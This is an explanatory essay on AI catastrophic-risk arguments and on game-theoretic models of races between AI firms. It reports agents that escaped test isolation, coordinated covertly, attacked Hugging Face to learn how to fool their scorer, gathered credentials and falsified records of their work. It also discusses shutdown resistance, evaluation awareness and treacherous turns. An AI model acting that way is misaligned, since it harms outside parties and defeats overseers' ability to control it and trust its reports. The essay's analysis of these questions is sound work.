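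In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed the steps and put a probability on each. His estimates cover the period to 2070, and each assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents that make and carry out plans, at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
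| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. The estimates are judgements, and the total is sensitive to them. If a reader treats the first two steps as certain because companies are now competing to build such agents, the total rises to about 10%. Doubling the third estimate as well raises it to about 20%.

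The main dispute is over the three middle steps, from misalignment to humanity's loss of power. Stuart Russell's example of a household robot whose only job is to fetch its owner's coffee makes the arguments easier to follow.

### Could a brilliant machine have a trivial goal?

In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. A "goal" here is whatever the system's behaviour reliably works towards. A chess program, for example, still plays to win as it gets stronger. Likewise, a brilliant robot built to fetch coffee wouldn't necessarily find the task pointless and take up something nobler.

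Some moral philosophers disagree. They think that anyone who fully understood what was right would be moved to do it, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would reason its way to decency. The usual reply is that a machine could know what people value without caring about it, as a skilled con artist does. This reply seems stronger, but the thesis is only about what is possible. It implies that intelligence alone can't be relied on to make a machine kind, not that a system trained on human writing and human approval is likely to have a strange goal.

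### Why would it resist being switched off?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines and gather resources, because all of these would help it win at chess. Bostrom generalized this as the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. These aims include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.

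A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee would have reason to stay running, acquire money and protect its goal from change, even if it had no fear of death or love of money. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The robot could use money to buy beans. If its owner planned to reprogram it to make tea, stopping the owner would lead to more coffee.

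Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that writers on the subject tend to merge three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Likewise, a coffee robot that gave enough weight to the neighbours' property wouldn't raid their kitchen. The argument therefore works only if the robot cares about almost nothing but coffee, or far too little about people. How likely developers are to build such a robot depends on how they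 give a system its goals.

### Setting a goal and checking it

Because developers reward behaviour instead of writing goals directly into a model, training can go wrong even when everyone means well.

Suppose the owner scores the robot on whether a full cup is on the desk at eight. The robot might serve yesterday's coffee or take a visitor's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective in a way that violates its intention. Thorstad gives real cases. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, meant to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top. It stood the red brick on end instead of stacking it.

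The robot can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. If the coffee machine stood by the window throughout training, the robot may have learned to fetch whatever is by the window. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When it was moved to a place with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would do this, and it refused for the right moral reasons. The refusal is a good answer to the fear of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but it only shows what the model says when asked. A model may act differently when working towards a score.

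It is also hard to check whether a system is safe, because it may behave well only when it is watched. An owner who penalises the robot for opening the neighbours' door may teach it to open the door only when the owner is away. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that power-seeking often produces results that earn rewards, so penalties may teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is monitoring it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. In the worst case, which Grey and Segerie call a treacherous turn, a system appears aligned during training and reveals other priorities once it is in use and capable enough.

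### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions move the world from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a score, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward. The power of a state is, roughly, the best result an agent could achieve from it, averaged over many possible reward functions.

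A small version with the coffee robot shows the idea. The robot can let its owner switch it off, or it can block the switch and then settle in the kitchen, the hall or the study. Only the final state counts. If each of these four outcomes gets a random score between 0 and 1, "off" has the highest score a quarter of the time, so blocking the switch is optimal for three-quarters of the possible sets of scores. It also leads to more power. The best available score averages 1/2 for a robot that is off and 3/4 for one that can choose among three rooms. With n rooms, the share of cases in which blocking is optimal is

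n ÷ (n + 1)

which reaches 99% with 99 rooms.

The general proof relies on symmetry, so the scores don't have to be evenly spread. If a set of scores ranks "off" highest, swapping the scores of "off" and "kitchen" gives another possible set, in which the robot does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with the right symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. This answers critics who say that people merely project their own ambition onto machines. The robot in the example has no ambition, and it blocks the switch because most of the outcomes it might be rewarded for require it to be running.

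The theorem is about optimal policies, though, which training may not produce. Turner and colleagues left extending the result to trained systems for future work and made no claim about when AI might seek power on a large scale. Turner has since argued that reward isn't what trained systems optimise, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes. Later theorems cover some suboptimal decision-makers and some agents with learned goals, but they need their own assumptions.

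"Most reward functions" also means most possible ones, and developers don't choose among them at random. They are looking for the quarter of cases in which the robot accepts the switch. If they could find those reliably, the other three-quarters wouldn't matter.

An optimal agent sometimes takes the route to less power. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the lower-power state is better for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions.

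Finally, the theorem doesn't specify how much power an agent will seek. Both blocking a switch and conquering the world count as seeking power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but argues that it predicts behaviour better if agents can expect a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, a situation nobody has observed.

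### Yudkowsky and Soares: everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin by arguing that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can inspect a trained system to find out what goals it has.

They compare this with evolution, which "trained" people to pass on their genes. People came to like sweet food and sex, which once served that purpose, and then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A robot trained to please its owner by making coffee might similarly end up pursuing something that went along with the owner's pleasure during training, such as a certain facial expression. A far more capable robot could find ways to produce that expression without making coffee, or even without involving its owner.

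Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost none of the goals an AI might acquire in training would be best achieved in a world where people thrive. A superintelligence would have other uses for the energy and materials that people live on, and it would have a reason to stop them from building a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win, just as a weak chess player can't predict which moves a grandmaster will use to beat him. They also think that developers get only one real attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here they would have to test their methods on AI too weak to take over, then rely on those methods with AI strong enough to do so.

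Reviewers disagreed about the book. David Shariatmadari in *The Guardian* found it clear and took its warning seriously, while Jacob Aron in *New Scientist* rejected its argument. Adam Becker in *The Atlantic* called such doomsayers useful idiots for the AI industry.

The more useful criticism came from people who also think advanced AI could be very dangerous. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book's claim about a single attempt depends on a sudden leap in ability, which it barely argues for. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from the failures of slightly weaker systems. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book moved too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophic misalignment. He also found the comparison with evolution weak, because developers can test a model, look inside it and retrain it for the goal they want,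 none of which evolution can do. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was more sympathetic to the basic argument but found the book's story of a takeover less convincing.

MacAskill's objection, the most serious, is that if the robot's idea of good coffee is slightly wrong, the owner gets slightly bad coffee. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a small error grows when a powerful system pursues its goal without limit, since the best possible world by a slightly wrong measure may have no people in it. That is plausible for a system that maximises one quantity, but much less so for one with many moderate aims, and nobody knows which kind training will produce. The book doesn't justify its near-certainty, but a reader can reject that and still worry about having only one attempt.

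### The view that AI is normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor liken AI to electricity and object in their essay to treating it as a separate species. They mean "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction, and a recommendation about how to treat AI. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, they consider the usual conception of superintelligence "incoherent".

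Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and they would limit an AI's power directly. The owner of the coffee robot can withhold the neighbours' key, cap the robot's spending, record what it does and put the master switch out of its reach, so she doesn't have to get its values exactly right. Industries have long used similar controls, such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

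They also point out that businesses rarely let a system make important decisions before it has worked well on minor ones. A robot that would rob a café to get a cup of coffee would therefore probably show its poor judgement long before anyone let it control a car.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, objects to inferring that AI resembles past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. The criticism is fair up to a point, since a technology can spread slowly and still be new in kind. Electricity took decades to reach most homes, but it could not try to evade its safety controls, as an AI system might. In a more practical objection quoted by Prospect, Daniel Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that people already catch AI systems telling what look like deliberate lies, even though neither their instructions nor their training was meant to produce them. A record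 of good behaviour on small jobs is less reassuring if the system can misreport what it did.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. In a joint essay in *Asterisk* in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and others agreed that alignment is unsolved and that a sufficiently strong AGI, if it arrived in the near future, would not be a normal technology. They still disagree about whether such a system is coming soon. Until it does, locks and cut-offs are sensible precautions on either view, provided they work.

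### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In January 2026 there was still little evidence about power-seeking in real systems. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence of specification gaming and growing evidence of goal misgeneralisation, but no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking. It suggests that current systems probably weren't sophisticated enough. That may be right, but the lack of examples shouldn't count as evidence that more sophisticated systems will seek power.

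Six months later OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent was meant to work in isolation, with no internet access and no contact with the others. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

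The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer did not check how they got their answers, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the effort did not improve the score.

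Suppose a robot's owner asks it for coffee when there are no beans in the house. The robot finds a cup elsewhere, predicts that the owner will ask whether it brewed the coffee itself, and breaks into a neighbour's house to find out how owners check this.

OpenAI says that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, information and credentials that might help the group, much as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. But some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their tasks, to get information for the rest. This counts against the theory's idea of a general drive for self-preservation, although an agent working for the group's success might make that sacrifice.

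The incident also weakens the reassurance Thorstad drew from GPT-4o's good answer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not harm outside systems, then went ahead when another agent gave it permission. Most agents broke the rule against harming outside systems even though nearly all could state it, but the rule had some effect, since a few agents refused to take part.

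The agents showed little sign of hostility to people. In Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped to analyse the attack says the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the investigation, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The agents learned to falsify these records to fool the scorer, but the records would mislead a human reader just as well.

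Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have said that their models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents involved three models and three outside organisations, in tests that had been set up wrongly. The incidents across companies could mean that similar training produces similar behaviour, or that several companies had poor test security.

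### Early loss of control, or careless testing?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. Law professor Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, attributes the incident to ordinary firms cutting corners and argues that OpenAI benefits from describing its own failure as proof of how powerful its models are. She quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

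Much of what OpenAI disclosed in August supports Klonick, who wrote in July, before the detailed reports appeared. The company had not applied its normal safeguards to the test. The monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but nothing like it was running on these tests. One team had noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May. A second alert came on 27 June, and staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

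But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why they went where they did. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and sent each other unauthorised messages during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training sometimes rewarded the probing. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. That admission is more credible than the talk of a warning shot, because the company gains nothing from saying that it rewarded the wrong behaviour.

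People did not lose control under the strict definition, since Hugging Face cut the agents off and OpenAI later stopped them. But OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with an attack that had begun on 11 July, and during that time the agents also broke into more of OpenAI's internal systems. The evidence best fits a failure of alignment that poor security allowed to become an attack. How worrying that is depends on whether the behaviour goes away when developers fix the conditions that produced it, which further tests could establish.

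| Test | Result that would point to a deeper control problem | Result that would point to careless testing |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same models with normal safeguards | Agents keep looking for ways out, but less visibly | Break-ins all but disappear |
| Let agents report that a task is impossible | They go on gathering access anyway | They report it and stop |
| Stop rewarding cheating in training | It returns in new forms as models improve | It stays rare in later models |
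| Make it useful to mislead a human supervisor | Agents do so | They don't |

OpenAI has a partial result for the first test. The tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT. This strongly supports Klonick's reading but doesn't quite settle it, because a proportional drop would still leave about seven of 700 attackers, and in July a single agent set up the main message board.

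No one has published results from the other tests for these models. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions after serious incidents and thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

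## Why would competition make firms take risks they would rather avoid?

Klonick blamed July's break-in on ordinary firms cutting corners. Firms sometimes do that out of carelessness, but competition can also give a well-informed company a reason to cut corners even when it would prefer that nobody did. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how.

### Two firms and a prize of 100

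Suppose two firms compete to build AGI. The winner gets a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe leaves both firms with nothing. Each firm can be careful or fast.

- If both are careful, each has an equal chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49.
- If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time, but the risk rises to 10%. The fast firm can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72, and the careful one 18.
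- If both are fast, their chances are equal again and the risk is 20%. Each can expect 40.

If its rival is careful, a firm gets 72 by going fast and 49 by taking care. If its rival goes fast, it gets 40 by going fast and 18 by taking care. Each firm does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get 40, although both would have got 49 by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms may understand the problem perfectly and still go fast, because neither can fix it alone.

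A higher risk of catastrophe changes the game, even if the prize and the odds of winning stay the same.

| What the firms do | Risk 10% if one is fast, 20% if both | Risk 50% if one is fast, 70% if both | Risk 50% if one is fast, 90% if both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 49 each | 49 each | 49 each |
| One fast | 72 for the fast firm, 18 for the other | 40 for the fast firm, 10 for the other | 40 for the fast firm, 10 for the other |
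| Both fast | 40 each | 15 each | 5 each |

With risks of 50% and 70%, a firm does best by copying its rival. Mutual care and mutual haste are both Nash equilibria, so neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. The better choice depends on how much a firm trusts its rival to be careful. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, the expected value of care is 10 + 39p and that of haste is 15 + 25p, so care is better when p is above about 36%. When the risk from mutual haste reaches 90%, care is best whatever the rival does. A more dangerous technology can therefore make firms more careful, provided they recognise the danger.

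Writers disagree about which of these games the AI companies are playing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, treats AI development as a case where speed always beats restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, disputes this and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom, which is sensible because the answer depends heavily on that risk.

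The executives' statements don't settle whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. But firms in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, because they too prefer the payoff of 49 from a joint pause to the 40 from a race. The difference is whether a firm would keep its promise to pause if it could break it unnoticed. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, which suggests he was worried about cheating as well as trust.

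### The losses that neither firm counts

In the first game, a firm that switches from care to haste against a careful rival gains 23, and its rival loses 31. If a catastrophe would also make everyone else lose 10,000, the switch adds 800 to their expected losses by raising the risk from 2% to 10%. The firm leaves this loss, which economists call an externality, out of its decision because other people bear it.

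If the two firms merged, they would stop harming each other but would still ignore the harm to outsiders. With no competitors, the merged firm would pay at most 1 to cut the risk of losing its prize from 2% to 1%. The same cut would be worth 100 to everyone else.

Most formal models of AI races share this limitation, so "cooperation" in them means what suits the firms. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a disaster affects firms only by ending their profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

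Outsiders can also gain from speed. If AGI led to new medicines, patients would benefit from getting them sooner, and the developer would capture only part of that benefit. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible could therefore argue that companies are moving too slowly. The externality argument supports caution only if haste is expected to harm outsiders more than it helps them.

Firms may even stay in a race that they expect to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

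In the two-firm example, competition can make firms take risks they would rather avoid if each firm loses 100 in a catastrophe instead of getting nothing. Suppose both move fast and the risk of catastrophe is 70%. Each can expect 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 100 = −55. If one quits and the other continues alone with a 60% risk, the quitter can expect −0.6 × 100 = −60. Both therefore stay in, though each would get 0 if nobody built the technology. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may support regulation out of self-interest, because common rules would relieve the pressure on them.

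### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race to examine what makes racing more dangerous. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

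A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rival. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

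s = μ ÷ (e × n)

Teams take every precaution if this value is 1 or more. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. Safety increases with μ, the importance of skill, because skimping on safety then gives a team less of an advantage.

The next table puts some sample values into the formulas for the risk of disaster, with μ set at 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
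|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. With full information and e = 1, a leader whose capability is 0.3 above the next team's chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Frontier developers publish their test scores, and only a few points separate the top three, so their race resembles the close, well-informed one that is most dangerous in the model.

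Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that having more firms increases risk. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can invest more in both speed and safety. This supports consolidation as a safety measure, though consolidation would also concentrate the power that Sanders fears.

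### What changes when firms can respond to each other

Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas real companies make decisions month after month and can retaliate. If two firms played the first game repeatedly, a firm that went fast while its rival was careful would gain an extra 23 in that round. The rival would then go fast too, and the firm that cheated would get 40 a round instead of 49. Even ignoring the danger that a catastrophe ends the game, cheating would lose money overall after three more rounds. But if the rival took four rounds to notice, the firm would gain 92, and it would take eleven rounds of retaliation to cancel that gain.

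*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* develops this idea in a model of two firms. Like the other 2026 studies of AI races, the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0, a pause, and 1, a full race. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster could strike and end their profits. The hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

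In this model, firms pace by keeping capability at the safety threshold. Whether self-interested firms do this depends on the effective hazard, λ, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold just as attractive as it is under the actual hazard.

| Effective hazard | What is stable | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | λ below 0.5 |
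| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing | λ from 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both | λ above 1 |

Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing does. If both firms race, each one's profit therefore grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and when the hazard is smaller than that, both prefer to race. The firms get the outcome they want and only outsiders may object, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise between the firms wouldn't help. A hazard that is "low" in this sense can still appall the public, because the limits that define "low" depend on how fast profits grow.

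In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once. That 1.5% difference is enough to make the leader race.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the limits in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. If capability is already far above the threshold, the firms would have to pause for a long time while still in danger, and the leader prefers to keep racing.

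Pacing is harder when capabilities are hidden, as they are when developers train models well before releasing them. If rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay L, the firm can race unnoticed and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before anyone responds. When the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the delay. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing works only if the delay is short enough, and when it is high, pacing can work with any delay.

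*Racing to Ruin* models how trust affects a race between firms in which stopping is permanent. If firms see each other's decisions at once and know each other to be rational, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster, but when it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection can do harm at moderate trust, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

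Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing how strong rivals are makes a race more dangerous when everyone makes a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are helped to hold back by learning whether a rival has kept to a slower pace while there is still time to respond. Companies that release new models every few weeks are closer to the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe. The finding by Armstrong and colleagues could become more relevant near the end of the race if the winner did take everything.

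### How much slower would a common rule be?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how competition affects the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from the first to the second, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that fixes the share of computing power every lab spends on making AI more capable, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%.

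Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of competition at the value that makes them choose this. The 69 months and the 6% are his own results, but they follow from those assumptions. Gan describes all the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of real risk. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked its output.

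Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab accepts it. Labs that decide jointly require a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which compensates them for getting their money later. A lab racing against two others requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again compensate for getting the money later, 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and 7.5 come from the fear of losing the prize.

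| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 6% |
| Common rule may add at most 12 months | 75% | 47% |
| Racing risk set at 25% | 25% | 4% |
| Every lab spends 25% of its computing on safety | 54% | 4% |
| Racing takes 36 months | 75% | 4% |

In the baseline result for the common rule, labs can spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is closer to halting that research than slowing it. If the rule can delay progress by at most a year, the risk falls only to 47%, which is still a large reduction but much smaller than the baseline one. When every lab has to spend more on safety, racing labs respond by spending more on capability research too, which cancels part of the benefit.

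In Gan's model, a company also achieves little by leading by example. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, since in their model a credible commitment to caution makes rivals slow down too. The two-firm example shows how both results are possible. A rival that sees a firm commit to care does better by following when the risks are 50% and 70% (49 instead of 40), but by going fast when they are 10% and 20% (72 instead of 49).

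In Gan's model, the race would also end if labs immediately shared every capability finding. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. Gan concedes that real open-source releases come late, leave out private work and reach foreign rivals.

### Do people behave this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the payoffs. The player ahead at the end won 100, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of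 a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had registered two main hypotheses before the experiment, and the data supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

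The rules may partly explain the first result. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe has an expected payoff of 59. Choosing Unsafe just once wins the race and raises the expected payoff to about 103 if the maximum risk is 60%, or about 99 if it is 90%. The higher maximum greatly reduced the expected payoff from constant risk-taking but hardly affected the payoff from occasional risk-taking.

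Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and the odds were roughly 80% higher in the fullest analysis. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later. The evidence on falling behind was weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and barely so.

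These exploratory results are ideas to test in the next experiment, because a search through many patterns can turn up some by chance. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show whether competition made people less careful. An unsafe choice put only the player's own winnings at risk, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger others. Still, the coordination models would predict the players' tendency to respond to a rival's haste by rushing too.

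Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the same game. The models behaved very differently from one another, and some could recite the rules but lost track of the score, which makes the models poor stand-ins for company executives.

### When customers and courts reward caution

The two-firm example assumes that haste costs a firm nothing unless there is a catastrophe. If customers could recognise a hasty product and the hasty firm lost 25 in sales as a result, the payoffs in the first game would change. Against a careful rival, a firm would get 47 from haste and 49 from care. Against a hasty rival, it would get 15 from haste and 18 from care. Both firms would therefore take care without any agreement. The self-driving car industry, in which the cautious Waymo outlasted its rivals, fits this pattern.

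*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how competition could affect spending on AI safety. In the model, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Bad answers cost the agencies money through fines or a damaged reputation, and both the agencies and the supplier can pay for extra safety training. Competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others.

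The desire to take business from rivals also drives Gan's labs to hurry. This desire encourages safety when a firm suffers from its own accidents soon enough to change what it does. If the rewards for being first arrive before the accidents, it encourages speed instead.

In Tsoy's model, the supplier may invest too little in safety because the fees it negotiates don't fully reward it for the benefit to its customers. Frontier developers are usually in the supplier's position. The model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

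That exclusion matters because lawsuits and lost customers can hurt a firm only if it survives. In the first game, a law making each firm pay 300 after a catastrophe would make care the better choice whatever the rival did, if the firms could pay. Neither could, because the catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Liability for extreme harm therefore works only if someone solvent, such as an insurer, can pay, and if courts and insurers survive the harm.

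Companies might also gain from working on safety together. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) argues that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers join, so it should be possible to design arrangements in which cooperating is each developer's best choice. This seems most plausible for methods that every company can use, such as better tests.

### What the models leave out

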